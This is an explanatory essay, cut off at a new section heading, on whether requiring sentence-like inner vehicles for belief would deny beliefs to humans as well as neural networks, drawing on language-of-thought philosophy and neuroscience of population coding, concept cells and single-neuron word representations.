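# Distributed coding in the brain and the demand for sentence-like beliefs in machines

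## Belief, mental sentences and the argument for equal treatment

The parity argument in the philosophy of mind is an objection to accounts on which a system has beliefs only if the inner states that carry them have the structure of sentences. Artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, seem to fail this sentence standard because they hold information in patterns of activity across very many simple units. Proponents of the parity argument reply that human brains hold information in much the same way. If the standard disqualifies the networks, it disqualifies people as well, and since people do have beliefs, the standard must be wrong.

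The argument grew out of an older dispute about the human mind. From the 1970s the American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people think in an inner language with its own words and sentences. In the 1980s a rival school, connectionism, modelled the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections, with no apparent inner sentences. Engineers now build networks that answer questions and carry out tasks, and philosophers want to know whether anything inside them counts as a belief. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) calls the theory that would settle such questions "psychosemantics". Part of that theory would give the physical conditions for having beliefs and similar states. He thinks that at least partial theories, for certain AI systems or certain states, should be possible. The sentence standard is one strict condition that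 such a theory might include.

### What a belief is, and what carries it

A belief is the attitude of taking a proposition to be true. Ann believes that John called Mary if she takes that proposition to be true. If she instead hopes or fears that John called Mary, her attitude is different but the proposition is the same. Philosophers group belief with hope, fear, desire and intention as propositional attitudes, a term that goes back to Bertrand Russell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, philosophers agree on little about propositions except that each one determines a truth condition, which is all this section needs. The proposition that John called Mary is true just in case John made the call and Mary received it. The proposition that Mary called John involves the same two people and the same relation, but either proposition can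 be true while the other is false.

The proposition is the content of Ann's belief. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries this content, in her case presumably a state of her brain. A note on the kitchen table and a voice message can carry the same content, though they have almost nothing physical in common with each other or with Ann's brain. Vehicles also differ in format, the way their make-up allows them to carry content. Familiar formats are sentences, maps and images, and a less familiar one is the vector, a list of numbers such as the activity levels of the units in a network.

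In *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), two current defenders of the view, use the example of a red dog to show how much format matters. One can delete the word "red" from the phrase "a red dog" and leave the rest intact, but one cannot do the same to a picture of a red dog, because the part of the picture that shows the colour also shows the shape. The phrase has discrete constituents, which are parts that have their own meaning and combine by rule into larger meaningful parts. In "John called Mary", "called Mary" is a constituent but "John called" is not, although both are parts of the string.

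The content of Ann's belief has parts (John, Mary, the calling), but it does not follow that the belief's vehicle has corresponding parts. Suppose Ann and a friend agree that a lamp in the window will mean that John called Mary. The lit lamp then carries the whole content, but no part of the lamp stands for John. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) make the same point in a footnote to *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, the paper that gave the dispute with connectionism its classic form. They note that both sides can agree that a thought has a complex content while disagreeing about whether the mental representation has any inner structure. Fodor therefore needed a further argument to get from structured contents to inner sentences.

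### Why Fodor concluded that beliefs are relations to inner sentences

His account has two layers. The lower one concerns representations of any format. For Ann to believe that John called Mary, Fodor held, is for her to stand in a certain relation to a mental representation that means that John called Mary. In general form:

X believes that p exactly when some inner representation, S, has the meaning that p and X stands in the relation believes\* to S.

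The asterisk marks a psychological relation that scientists have yet to describe in detail. It consists in the role S has in Ann's mind, such as serving as a premise in her reasoning and combining with her desires to produce action. Philosophers often use the phrase "S is in her belief box" as a placeholder for that role. On this view, thinking is a causal sequence of such representations. If Ann also believes that Mary takes calls only at home, the two representations together may cause a third that means Mary is at home.

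This layer does not involve sentences, and S could be as simple as the lamp. The upper layer is the claim that mental representations are compositional: complex ones contain simpler ones as parts, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings and arrangement of the parts. Fodor took "parts" literally. He held that anyone who has a complex representation in mind also has its parts in mind, as items that could occur in other representations. He supported this with two arguments adapted from Noam Chomsky's work on natural language.

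The argument from productivity starts from the fact that there seems to be no limit to what people can think. Ann can think that John called Mary, that John called Mary's daughter, that John called Mary's daughter's daughter, and so on with no obvious end. Her brain is finite, so it cannot store a separate representation for each thought. It could instead build them from a finite stock of inner words, using rules of combination that can be reapplied to their own results. The argument's weakness is that this unlimited capacity is an idealization, since nobody ever has more than finitely many thoughts. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland supported this objection with the sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such sentences overload memory, and that others with repeated embedding are easy, such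 as the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. They still did not rest their case on productivity, because an opponent can always reject the idealization.

Systematicity needs no such idealization. Anyone who can think that John called Mary can also think that Mary called John. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast a speaker of a language with a traveller who has memorized a phrase book. The traveller may know one phrase but not its reverse, because each entry has to be learned separately. If thoughts were like that, some people should be able to have one thought about John and Mary but not the other, and there seem to be no such people. We would expect the two abilities to go together if both thoughts consist of the same three parts in a different order. The parts must also be of the right kind. Suppose a network has one basic feature for John-as-caller and another for John-as-called. These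 features are no more closely related to each other than either is to a feature for having a handle, so they don't explain why anyone who can have one thought can have the other. The explanation requires role-filler binding, a way of marking which role an item plays while the item itself stays the same. Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to bet that most animals are systematic too, so that a creature able to learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn the reverse. Porot and Mandelbaum are more cautious, and point out that the main evidence comes from language use and introspection, neither of which is available for animals or for infants who do not yet speak.

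Both arguments are inferences to the best explanation, so their strength depends on how good the rival explanations are. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn could write that no other explanation of systematicity was available. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that this is no longer so, because neural networks now produce the behaviours that researchers once took as support for symbolic processing in people. However, the networks may produce these behaviours by implementing symbol systems of their own, and they produce them only after training on data that came from symbol systems. Even so, systematic behaviour alone no longer settles what kind of process produces it.

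Even if both of Fodor's arguments succeeded, they would not establish the sentence standard. They are about how human thought in fact works, while the standard is a condition on every possible believer. Birds fly with feathers, but bats and aeroplanes fly without them. To get from Fodor's conclusion to the sentence standard, someone has to argue that sentence-like vehicles, or something that only such vehicles can supply, are part of what believing is.

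### Three versions of the language of thought

How much the standard demands depends on what counts as sentence-like. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, sets a useful minimum. A language-like system has constituents that act as subject and predicate. These combine into something that works as a simple sentence, and simple sentences combine into complex ones. Real languages have more, such as the words "all" and "some", but a system that falls short of this minimum would hardly count as language-like.

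The representational version of the language of thought hypothesis is the claim that some thoughts have sentence-like structure, however they are processed. William of Ockham defended it in the fourteenth century, before anyone had a theory of computation. Chalmers, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, finds it plausible and hard to deny. For example, people judge that Biden is president and that Biden is from Delaware, and it is natural to suppose that the same representation of Biden is part of both judgments.

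The classical version is much stronger. On this view, thinking is computation over discrete symbols that are basic both in meaning and in processing. An inner word for John would be the smallest item that has meaning and also the smallest item that the mind's operations act on. Its internal make-up would make no difference to those operations, just as the shape of the letter x makes no difference in algebra. Fodor was drawn to this version because it explains how a physical thing can reason. A machine can derive "P" from any representation of the form "P and Q" by responding to the form alone, and if "P and Q" is true, so is "P". The same operation works for every pair of sentences, which would also explain why people who can draw one inference of this kind can draw the others. The arguments from productivity and from the systematicity of thoughts do not establish this version. As the Stanford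 Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, neither mentions computation.

The nonclassical version lies between these two. It claims that sentence-like representations undergo computations that do not operate on discrete basic symbols. A neural network could work this way. Its representation of John might be a pattern over many units, each of which also helps represent other things. The computations take place among individual units, which mean little by themselves, but the patterns still combine in a regular way into larger patterns for whole propositions. Accepting either the classical or the nonclassical version means accepting the representational one, but Ockham shows that one can accept the representational version without accepting either of the others.

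Chalmers and Piccinini use the word "computational" differently. Chalmers uses "computational language of thought hypothesis" for the classical version, which he rejects. Piccinini uses "Computational LOT" for the claim that some kind of computation processes the sentence-like representations. This claim covers both the classical and nonclassical versions, and he accepts it. So Chalmers can argue against the "computational" hypothesis and Piccinini for it without disagreeing. Chalmers does offer "classical" and "nonclassical" as alternative labels for the two ways of computing over mental sentences, which brings him close to Piccinini's usage.

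Chalmers and Piccinini draw the line between classical and nonclassical versions somewhat differently. Chalmers asks whether the basic units of meaning are also the basic units of processing. Piccinini asks whether the representations are digital, meaning strings of discrete states that belong to a finite number of types and that the system can reliably tell apart. By their own tests, both reject the classical version for the human mind. A language model on an ordinary computer is harder to classify, because the hardware is digital but the model represents words as vectors whose individual numbers often have no clear meaning. By Chalmers's test, which the definitions above follow, such a model's sentence-like representations, if it has any, are nonclassical.

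### The argument in six steps

The parity argument runs as follows.

1. A system has beliefs only if the vehicles of those beliefs are sentence-like. (This is the sentence standard.)
2. Human brains use distributed population codes: they carry information in the joint activity of many neurons, each of which takes part in many representations.
3. Such codes are not sentence-like.
4. So, by the sentence standard, humans have no beliefs.
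5. Humans do have beliefs.
6. So the sentence standard is false, and nobody can use it to show that machines have no beliefs.

These steps combine material from several writers, and the whole argument should not be attributed to any one of them. The first four are closest to an argument by the philosopher Martin Davies, whose *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991) set out to show a tension between connectionism and the commonsense idea that we are thinkers. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, reconstructs his reasoning in detail. Someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors can infer that Oscar is unmarried and that Elmer is unmarried. For Davies, common sense attributes both inferences to a single capacity, mastery of the concept of a bachelor, and he takes a single capacity to require a single inner state responsible for both. Distributed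 networks typically have no such state. The connectionist Paul Smolensky had acknowledged that in his networks the patterns for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar have a family resemblance but no common core. Davies concluded that if such networks turn out to be the best account of our inner architecture, then we are not believers.

Davies's argument differs from steps 1 to 4 in two ways. First, he requires that each concept have one uniform realization, which Egan notes is not enough for a language of thought, because the uniform states need not form a language. Second, his conclusion depends on how the science turns out, whereas step 2 presents the matter as known.

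Davies also foresaw the move in steps 5 and 6. He imagined a critic who treats it as beyond question that people have beliefs. He replied that such a critic must hold that being a thinker requires only the right behaviour. This is behaviourism, which Davies thought also fits poorly with common sense. Rather than accept it, he preferred to take seriously the possibility that there are no beliefs.

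Egan argues that this is a false choice. On her reading, everyday talk of belief commits us to inner states that have contents and cause behaviour and other mental states, but it leaves entirely open how those states are built. She describes a robot that behaves exactly like a person while Martian scientists control its limbs and speech remotely. The robot is not a believer, because its own inner states do not produce its behaviour. So we can stop requiring a particular architecture for belief without counting everything that behaves like a believer as one. Egan was writing about people, but the point also applies to machines.

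Her evidence is partly developmental. Children have the concepts of belief and desire by the age of six or seven, and nothing suggests that they hold any view about whether the causes of behaviour are discrete structures in the head. Adults agree closely on who believes what, but their ideas about what beliefs are made of vary widely or are missing altogether. This is good evidence about the everyday concept, but weaker evidence about belief itself if science can discover the nature of belief. People used the word "water" competently for centuries without any opinion about hydrogen. A defender of the sentence standard could say that beliefs are inner sentences in the way that water is H2O, and that children's ignorance of this is irrelevant. But the standard would then be justified only if Fodor's theory of human thought succeeds, which depends on whether the brain has sentence-like vehicles,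 the subject of steps 2 and 3.

### Which machines the standard would exclude

Some machines meet the standard. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, AI systems that store English sentences in a memory and act on them. These sentences clearly have meanings, and having a given sentence in memory directly affects what the agent does. The paper concludes that language agents have beliefs and desires in Fodor's sense, with English as their language of thought. The sentence standard is therefore an obstacle to attributing beliefs to a bare neural network, considered without such a memory.

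A machine with sentence-like representations does not necessarily have beliefs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that even for Fodor a representation must play the right role in the larger system, and that this is doubtful for language models, whose answers shift from one prompt to the next. Other objections have nothing to do with sentences in the head. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) denies that language models have beliefs about what words mean, partly because they learn only to predict tokens (words or pieces of words) and process information quite differently from human speakers. The argument for equal treatment does not answer this objection, because it depends on a similarity between models and people, and the objection rests on a difference between them.

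### Which steps defenders of the language of thought deny

Steps 1, 2 and 3 together imply step 4, which contradicts step 5. At least one of steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 must therefore be false, but logic alone doesn't determine which. A proponent of the parity argument accepts the neuroscience and rejects the standard. An eliminativist, who holds that there are no beliefs, rejects step 5. Someone who is sure that the standard is correct and that humans have beliefs can instead conclude that the brain must contain sentence-like vehicles.

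Most defenders of the language of thought object to step 3, the claim that population codes are not sentence-like, but for different reasons. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that the brain may be a connectionist network at the level of neurons, but they deny that this reveals anything about the architecture of thought, because a network can implement a classical symbol system much as a computer's circuits do. On their view, population codes would be the material of mental sentences, and anyone looking for sentence structure in the firing of neurons would be looking at the wrong level. Chalmers and Piccinini hold that distributed patterns can themselves have sentence-like structure, without a second level of symbols, so a code's being distributed does not show that it is not sentence-like. Chalmers adds that classicists misuse the word "implementation", because an algorithm that implements another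 must be a finer-grained version of it with the same inputs and outputs, and he thinks the most interesting neural networks do not meet this condition.

Some defenders have reason to reject the standard. Fodor applied his account only to core cases, in which a belief takes part in a mental process. Ann believes that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but she had probably never considered the matter, and Fodor did not suppose that her mind already contained a sentence with that meaning. He also allowed for images alongside mental sentences, and many of his successors agree that the mind uses several formats. Porot and Mandelbaum report that contemporary defenders tend to treat the language of thought as one working hypothesis among competitors. A person can conclude from the evidence that human thought is largely sentence-like and still accept that a believer could work in some other way.

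The argument also depends on using "sentence-like" in one sense throughout. If it means what the classical version requires, discrete symbols that are basic in meaning and in processing, then step 3 has a good deal in its favour. But step 1 becomes very hard to defend, because whether anyone has beliefs would then depend on whether a detailed theory of how the mind computes is true. If it means only what the representational version requires, step 1 is easier to accept, since Ann's belief that John called Mary must differ somehow from a belief that Mary called John. But step 3 is then in doubt, because a pattern over many neurons might mark that difference. Using the weak sense in step 1 and the strong sense in step 3 would make each step easier to defend, but the conclusion would not follow from them.

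The parity argument also depends on how much of human thought is sentence-like. Step 4 says that humans have no beliefs at all, which follows only if none of their vehicles meet the standard. Piccinini thinks the evidence supports a language of thought in people, but one of rather narrow scope, close to the inner speech that people notice in themselves. If he is right, the full parity argument fails at step 3 and a narrower one replaces it. Under the standard, Ann would still believe that John called Mary, which she can put into words, but she might not believe that there is a step behind her as she backs out of the door with her hands full.

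## How populations of neurons encode information

According to step 2 of the parity argument, human brains carry information in the joint activity of many neurons, each of which takes part in many representations. Neurons signal to each other mainly by spikes, brief electrical pulses, and experimenters usually measure a neuron's activity by its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. A brain could instead reserve one neuron for each thing it represents, such as a cell that fires only for John. Step 2 is true to the extent that real brains don't do this. The classic evidence that they don't concerns the direction in which a monkey moves its arm, which is much simpler than a belief.

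### The direction of a reach

Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986) trained rhesus monkeys to hold down a button at shoulder height and then reach for whichever of eight other buttons lit up. The targets were 12.5 centimetres from the central button, in directions spread about evenly through three-dimensional space. The researchers used fine electrodes to record from 282 neurons in the arm area of one monkey's motor cortex.

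In 41 of these neurons the firing rate did not vary reliably with the direction of the reach, and in 17 it varied without following a simple pattern. The other 224 had a preferred direction, which just means the direction of movement for which the neuron fires fastest. The rate fell off smoothly as the movement turned away from it:

rate = baseline + modulation × cos(angle between the movement and the preferred direction)

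The baseline is the neuron's middle rate, and the modulation is how far the rate rises above or drops below it. Such a neuron fires fastest for movements in its preferred direction, slowest for movements in the opposite direction, and at intermediate rates for directions in between. None of the neurons studied fired for only one or two neighbouring directions.

One such neuron says little about where the arm is going. Take a neuron that prefers 0 degrees, with a baseline of 20 spikes per second and a modulation of 10, and suppose that it fires at 28.7. In a flat plane the movement could be 30 degrees to either side of the preferred direction, because the cosine is the same for both. Random variation in the rate makes the uncertainty worse. Georgopoulos and colleagues therefore combined the neurons. They treated each one as an arrow along its preferred direction, gave the arrow a length equal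 to the rate minus the baseline, and added up the arrows:

population vector = sum over all neurons of (rate − baseline) × preferred direction

When a neuron fires below its baseline rate, the difference is negative and its arrow points opposite to its preferred direction, so a low rate is as informative as a high one.

Four neurons are enough to show how the sum works. Suppose their preferred directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees (right, up, left and down), each neuron has the baseline of 20 and modulation of 10 used above, and the arm moves at 30 degrees.

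| Preferred direction | Rate | Rate minus baseline | Contribution to the right | Contribution upwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 90° | 25.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 180° | 11.3 | −8.7 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 270° | 15.0 | −5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |

The contributions add up to 17.3 to the right and 10 upwards, so the arrow points at 30 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 10/17.3. All four neurons contribute to this estimate, though none of them prefers 30 degrees. If the neuron that prefers 90 degrees dies, the upward component drops to 5 and the arrow points to about 16 degrees. The estimate gets worse but does not disappear, and in a large population the loss of one neuron would hardly matter.

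With 224 neurons from one monkey, the population vector missed the true direction by 15.8 degrees on average. With 12 neurons picked at random, the average error was about 30 degrees, and 12 neurons from a second monkey gave nearly the same error.

Mathematics guarantees part of this success. Whenever neurons follow the cosine rule equally strongly and their preferred directions are evenly spread, the population vector must point the right way, as it does for the four imaginary neurons. The experiment showed that real neurons come close to meeting these conditions. The group also had preliminary results from a harder test, in which a population vector from 88 neurons predicted reaches from four new starting points in eight new directions. In a two-dimensional version of the task, monkeys had to wait up to three seconds before moving, and during the wait the vector already pointed in the direction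 of the coming reach. So the activity was not simply a by-product of the arm's motion.

These neurons fit the definition of a population code well, since nearly every one of them helps represent nearly every direction. Piccinini describes neural codes in general as compositional, with the activity of single neurons as the parts, and the population vector is a clear case. But its parts are not like words, since the neuron that prefers 90 degrees does not contribute to "30 degrees" in the way that "Mary" contributes to "John called Mary". A direction has no subject or predicate, so a code for directions could hardly have been sentence-like. The motor cortex shows that the brain uses distributed codes, but it can't show how the brain would encode content that has a subject and a predicate.

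### Neurons that respond to combinations

The reaching experiment varied only one thing, but neurons often respond to several things at once in the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for planning and short-term memory. A neuron's firing rate there may depend on both which picture the animal has seen and what it has to do next. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues called this mixed selectivity. They analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures shown in sequence, and argued that the mixing is useful if it is nonlinear.

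Mixing is linear if the effects of the different factors add up. Suppose an apple raises a neuron's firing rate by 5 spikes per second and a red light raises it by 3. If the two together raise it by 8, the mixing is linear. If a neuron instead responds only when the apple and the red light occur together, the mixing is nonlinear. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* notes that researchers have rarely found linear mixing in real neurons.

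The benefit has to do with what the next neuron can compute. To a first approximation, a neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Theorists call this a linear readout. Suppose a monkey sees an apple or a boat under a red or green light, and must press a lever only for an apple under green or a boat under red. One neuron has activity 1 for the apple and 0 for the boat, and another has activity 1 for red and 0 for green. A linear readout of these two neurons can't solve the task. The weights for apple and red must each exceed the threshold, but their sum must not. That is only possible if the threshold is negative, and then the readout would also fire for a boat under green, when both inputs are 0.

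A third neuron that fires only for an apple under red makes the task easy. If the first two neurons have a weight of 1 and the third has a weight of −2, the total is 1 for the two combinations that call for a press and 0 for the other two, so any threshold between 0 and 1 will work. A linearly mixed neuron would not have helped, because the readout could already add the first two inputs.

With two inputs, the gain is small. There are 16 ways to sort the four combinations into "press" and "don't press", and the readout can already manage 14 of them without the third neuron. The gain grows quickly with more factors. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that nonlinear mixing raises the dimensionality of a population's activity (roughly, the number of independent ways the pattern can vary), and that the number of classifications a linear readout can make grows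 exponentially with dimensionality.

This strengthens step 2 by giving a reason why a brain would spread information over many neurons that have no clear individual meanings. How the brain comes to have such neurons is less clear. In theory, random connections could produce them, but Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity seen in PFC*, found that simple models of this kind only partly matched the monkey recordings. Not all prefrontal neurons are mixed, either. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that in monkeys comparing numbers, some neurons were selective for number alone or for the decision alone, while others responded to combinations.

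### Concept cells and sparse coding

The findings that seem hardest to reconcile with step 2 come from human patients. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy sometimes place electrodes deep in the brain to find where seizures start, and some patients agree to take part in experiments while they are in place. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported that some neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is essential for memory, each responded to one particular person or thing. One fired for very different photographs of the actress Halle Berry and for her written name. Later work found cells that also respond across the senses. *Single neuron encoding of acoustic and linguistic information in the human hippocampus* (Puffay, Franch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of neurons that encode "Luke Skywalker" whichever sense the information comes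 through.

A concept cell looks rather like an inner word, because it responds to a particular person regardless of the view and seems to respond to little else. If the brain had exactly one such cell for each concept, step 2 would be false for concepts.

The brain almost certainly does not use just one neuron for each concept. Suppose a brain region contains 100 million neurons, and researchers record from 50 of them while showing pictures of 100 different people and things. If each concept had one cell, the chance of recording a cell for any of the 100 would be about 1 in 20,000. Yet researchers regularly find such cells, so many cells must respond to each concept. In 2006 Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated the proportion at between 0.2% and 1% of neurons. At 0.5%, each picture would activate half a million cells in the region, and the researchers could expect about 25 responses from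 their 50 neurons across the 100 pictures.

If a person has 20,000 concepts and each involves 0.5% of the neurons, the average neuron takes part in 100 of them. An experimenter who shows 100 pictures will usually find no more than one that drives a given cell, so the cell will seem to represent only one concept. Neuroscientists call a code sparse when only a small fraction of neurons is active for any one item. A sparse code is still distributed by the definition in step 2, because each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. The code in the motor cortex is more widely distributed, since nearly every neuron there contributes to every direction of movement.

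Some recent results suggest that hippocampal codes are not even very sparse. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) describes recordings from 498 hippocampal neurons in 15 epilepsy patients who listened to 47 minutes of podcast stories. Individual neurons responded to many unrelated words. On a scale from 0 (a neuron fires for a single word) to 1 (it fires equally for all words), the average was 0.91. Simulated populations of concept cells, based on Waydo's range of proportions, were far more selective than the real neurons. The results depend partly on a statistical model, which the team used to predict responses to 50,000 nouns from the recorded responses to words in the stories. Such a model could make the code look more distributed than it is, but the results held up when the team repeated the analysis with a method that favours sparse solutions.

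Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, found neurons that behaved more like the original concept cells. They recorded from 3,109 medial temporal neurons in 16 patients. In each trial, a patient read a question such as "Bigger?", saw two pictures one after the other, and picked the one that answered it. The activity of 597 neurons depended on the picture, and for 524 of these the question made no difference to the overall firing rate. Another group of neurons responded to the question, whatever the picture. One of them fired during every picture that followed the question "Older?". Only 50 neurons responded to specific combinations of picture and question, as nonlinear mixed selectivity would require.

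The way each team looked for responses may explain much of the disagreement. Bausch and colleagues used only pictures that had already produced selective responses in a screening session, so their 597 neurons are not a fair sample of the region. Yan and Hayden themselves suggest that isolated pictures without any surroundings favour dedicated cells, while running speech, with thousands of concepts in quick succession, favours overlapping ones. Nonlinear mixing lets a readout make more distinctions, while keeping picture and question apart lets what the brain learns about a hamburger under one question carry over to the next. The decoders that Bausch and colleagues trained did carry over in this way. A group of cells that represents the same thing in every combination is also more like a reusable word than anything in the motor cortex is. Step 2 holds either way, but step 3, the claim that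 such codes are not sentence-like, looks weaker if the brain often works as this experiment suggests.

### Word meanings in single human neurons

Until recently, almost everything known about how the brain represents word meanings came from scanners, which average over very large numbers of neurons. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, recorded 287 individual neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of 13 patients as they listened to sentences. The patients were awake during surgery to implant deep brain stimulators.

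The researchers used word embeddings to sort the words into nine categories, including food, animals, actions and family members. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that a computer derives from which words appear near each other in a large body of text. The firing of 48 neurons depended on the category, and most of these neurons responded to only one category. The researchers then trained a decoder, a statistical procedure that predicts the category from the neurons' activity, and tested it on new words. It was right 31% of the time in the main group of ten patients and 36% of the time with the pooled selective neurons of all 13 patients, compared with 11% for random guessing.

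So the activity carries some information about meaning, but not much. A decoder that is right a third of the time about whether a word is a food or an animal is far from identifying the word itself. The neurons did appear to track meaning and not just sound, because activity across the population differed more between "sun" and "son" than between words like "son" and "dad", which sound different but belong to the same category. Context also mattered. When patients heard the same words in scrambled order, the average selectivity of the neurons tested fell from 0.34 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. The decoder was right for 26% of the most predictable words but only 10% of the least predictable, which is no better than guessing. Some of what it detected may therefore have been an expectation formed from earlier words in the sentence.

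The hippocampal recordings that Yan and Hayden describe suggest an even stronger role for context. About a quarter of the neurons seemed unresponsive until the analysis let a neuron's response to the current word depend on the preceding words. Individual neurons' tuning also shifted from one story to another, but the pattern of similarities among words across the whole population was partly preserved. The team could decode single words from the population's activity, many of them exactly and nearly all the others closely. This result cannot be compared directly with the 31% in the prefrontal study, because the two teams recorded from different brain regions and used their decoders for different tasks.

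Other work from 2026 extends these findings to speaking and to a second language. Cai, Kfir and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models*, studied neurons in the frontal and temporal lobes during natural conversation. According to NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026), they recorded hundreds of neurons in eight epilepsy patients, and activity just before a patient spoke predicted the meanings and grammatical roles of the words that followed. Some neurons also tracked how words group into phrases, which matters for how the brain encodes whole sentences. Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine recorded hippocampal neurons in four people fluent in English and Spanish. *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* reports that some neurons gave correlated responses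 to equivalent words such as "tierra" and "earth". Baylor's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* describes the wider result as a shared neural structure for concepts in both languages. This result makes it less likely that the recordings merely reflect the sounds of particular words.

All of these studies had few patients, and doctors placed the electrodes where treatment required. But they all found that information about a word's meaning is spread over many neurons, even where some individual neurons are quite selective.

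### Why decoding is not the same as use

Most of this evidence comes from studies in which researchers use a decoder to infer some content from neural activity, then conclude that the activity encodes that content. But the decoder is the researchers' tool, and the brain may not do anything similar.

When Ann looks at John, the activity of her retinal cells must contain enough information to identify him, because her brain can recognize him by sight only through them. A powerful enough decoder could therefore identify John from that activity alone. It doesn't follow that her retinas represent John, or that any part of her brain reads his identity directly from them. Her brain must process the retinal signals much further before it can tell him from someone else.

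Neuroscientists often restrict themselves to linear decoders because, if a weighted sum of the neurons' activity is enough to recover a content, a single downstream neuron could in principle recover it too. This is a stronger result than showing that the information is present in some form, but it doesn't establish whether any neuron does recover it.

This doubt applies even to the population vector. When a monkey reaches, its muscles contract in a pattern that depends on the direction, so neurons that control muscles will also seem to encode direction. *Muscle and movement representations in the primary motor cortex* (1999) describes a wrist task that separates the two by having a monkey make the same movement in space with different muscle activity. Of 88 neurons, 28 varied with muscle activity and 44 with direction in space. In many neurons, the link to direction therefore seems to be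 more than a by-product of muscle control, but the original reaching task could not have shown this.

A more radical alternative is that the motor cortex mainly generates movement rather than representing its direction. On this view, the activity at each moment drives the activity at the next, and together the neurons produce the rising and falling signals that the muscles need. A neuron would still have a preferred direction, but representing that direction would not be its function. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System than Representational Tuning* argues for this view. The population vector would still point in the direction of the movement, because that depends only on the tuning of the neurons.

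Decoding can also fail to recover information that neurons carry. In *Population coding in mouse visual cortex*, the population vector was much worse than other methods at decoding which way a pattern was moving. Most of the neurons responded to two opposite directions, so their arrows tended to cancel out. Researchers using only the population vector would have badly underestimated how much information those neurons carried.

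Better evidence of use comes from linking neural activity to what the animal or person does. Bausch and colleagues found that the activity of both picture neurons and question neurons varied with how well patients performed. Courellis (2025) reports that the hippocampus represented a task in a more clearly separated form when people had discovered its hidden rule and could reason from it. These are correlations, though, and another factor, such as attention, might improve both the neural code and the performance. Interventions are more convincing. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome used weak currents to stimulate neurons in monkeys' visual cortex that responded most strongly to a particular direction of motion. The monkeys then tended to judge that moving dots were going in that direction, which is strong evidence that the brain uses this activity to judge motion.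 The studies of word meaning recorded neural activity but did not intervene on it in this way.

For the parity argument, the important question is in what form the brain uses the information. The word studies describe each word as a list of numbers and test whether neural activity varies with those numbers. In the prefrontal recordings of Jamali and colleagues, the difference in meaning between two words had a correlation of only 0.17 with the difference in neural activity. This correlation shows that words with related meanings tend to produce somewhat similar activity. It doesn't show whether the brain's later operations depend on those graded similarities, as expected on a nonclassical account, or only on which word it was, as expected on a classical one. So we can accept that the code is distributed and still be unsure what format the brain's operations use.

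### Movements, perceptions and words, but not stored beliefs

Step 2 is well supported for planned movements and for people and objects that someone sees, and recordings from single neurons now support it for the meanings of words that someone hears or is about to speak. Those recordings do not show whether it also holds for beliefs, because they did not compare sentences that patients believed with sentences that they did not. For example, Ann may hear the words "John called Mary" and believe them, doubt them, or know that they are false. The words mean the same in each case, so a neuron that tracks their meanings need not respond differently.

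Beliefs also last. When Ann is asleep or thinking about her tax return, she still believes that John called Mary, but a particular pattern of firing is very unlikely to continue all that time. Neuroscientists generally suppose that the brain stores such information in the strengths of the connections between neurons and turns it back into activity when the person needs it. A population code, however, is by definition read from activity. The closest work on single human neurons concerns memory. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* (Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted, 2025) investigates sparse codes in the hippocampus for memories of single events. After patients had repeatedly seen pictures together with questions, Bausch and colleagues found that the firing of picture neurons in one region predicted the firing of question neurons in the hippocampus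 a few hundredths of a second later, which may be a sign that connections had strengthened.

Applying step 2 to stored beliefs is therefore an extrapolation. It is a reasonable one, because if recalling that John called Mary means reactivating a pattern across many neurons, the connections that reactivate it probably involve many neurons too. But each belief might have its own set of connections, or the same connections might store many beliefs. We cannot tell which from recordings of neurons responding to words and pictures.

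## How the brain encodes who did what to whom

A brain could have population codes for John, for Mary and for calling, and still be unable to represent that John called Mary. If it simply activated all three patterns at once, it would be in the same state for the thought that Mary called John, because the patterns add up to the same total in any order. So the brain also needs role-filler binding, some way of marking who made the call. In "John called Mary", linguists call John, who acts, the agent and Mary, who is acted on, the patient.

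Binding matters for step 3 of the parity argument, the claim that population codes are not sentence-like. If a pattern over many neurons can distinguish agent from patient, it has one of the features that even a weak standard for being sentence-like requires.

### Agents and patients in the temporal lobe

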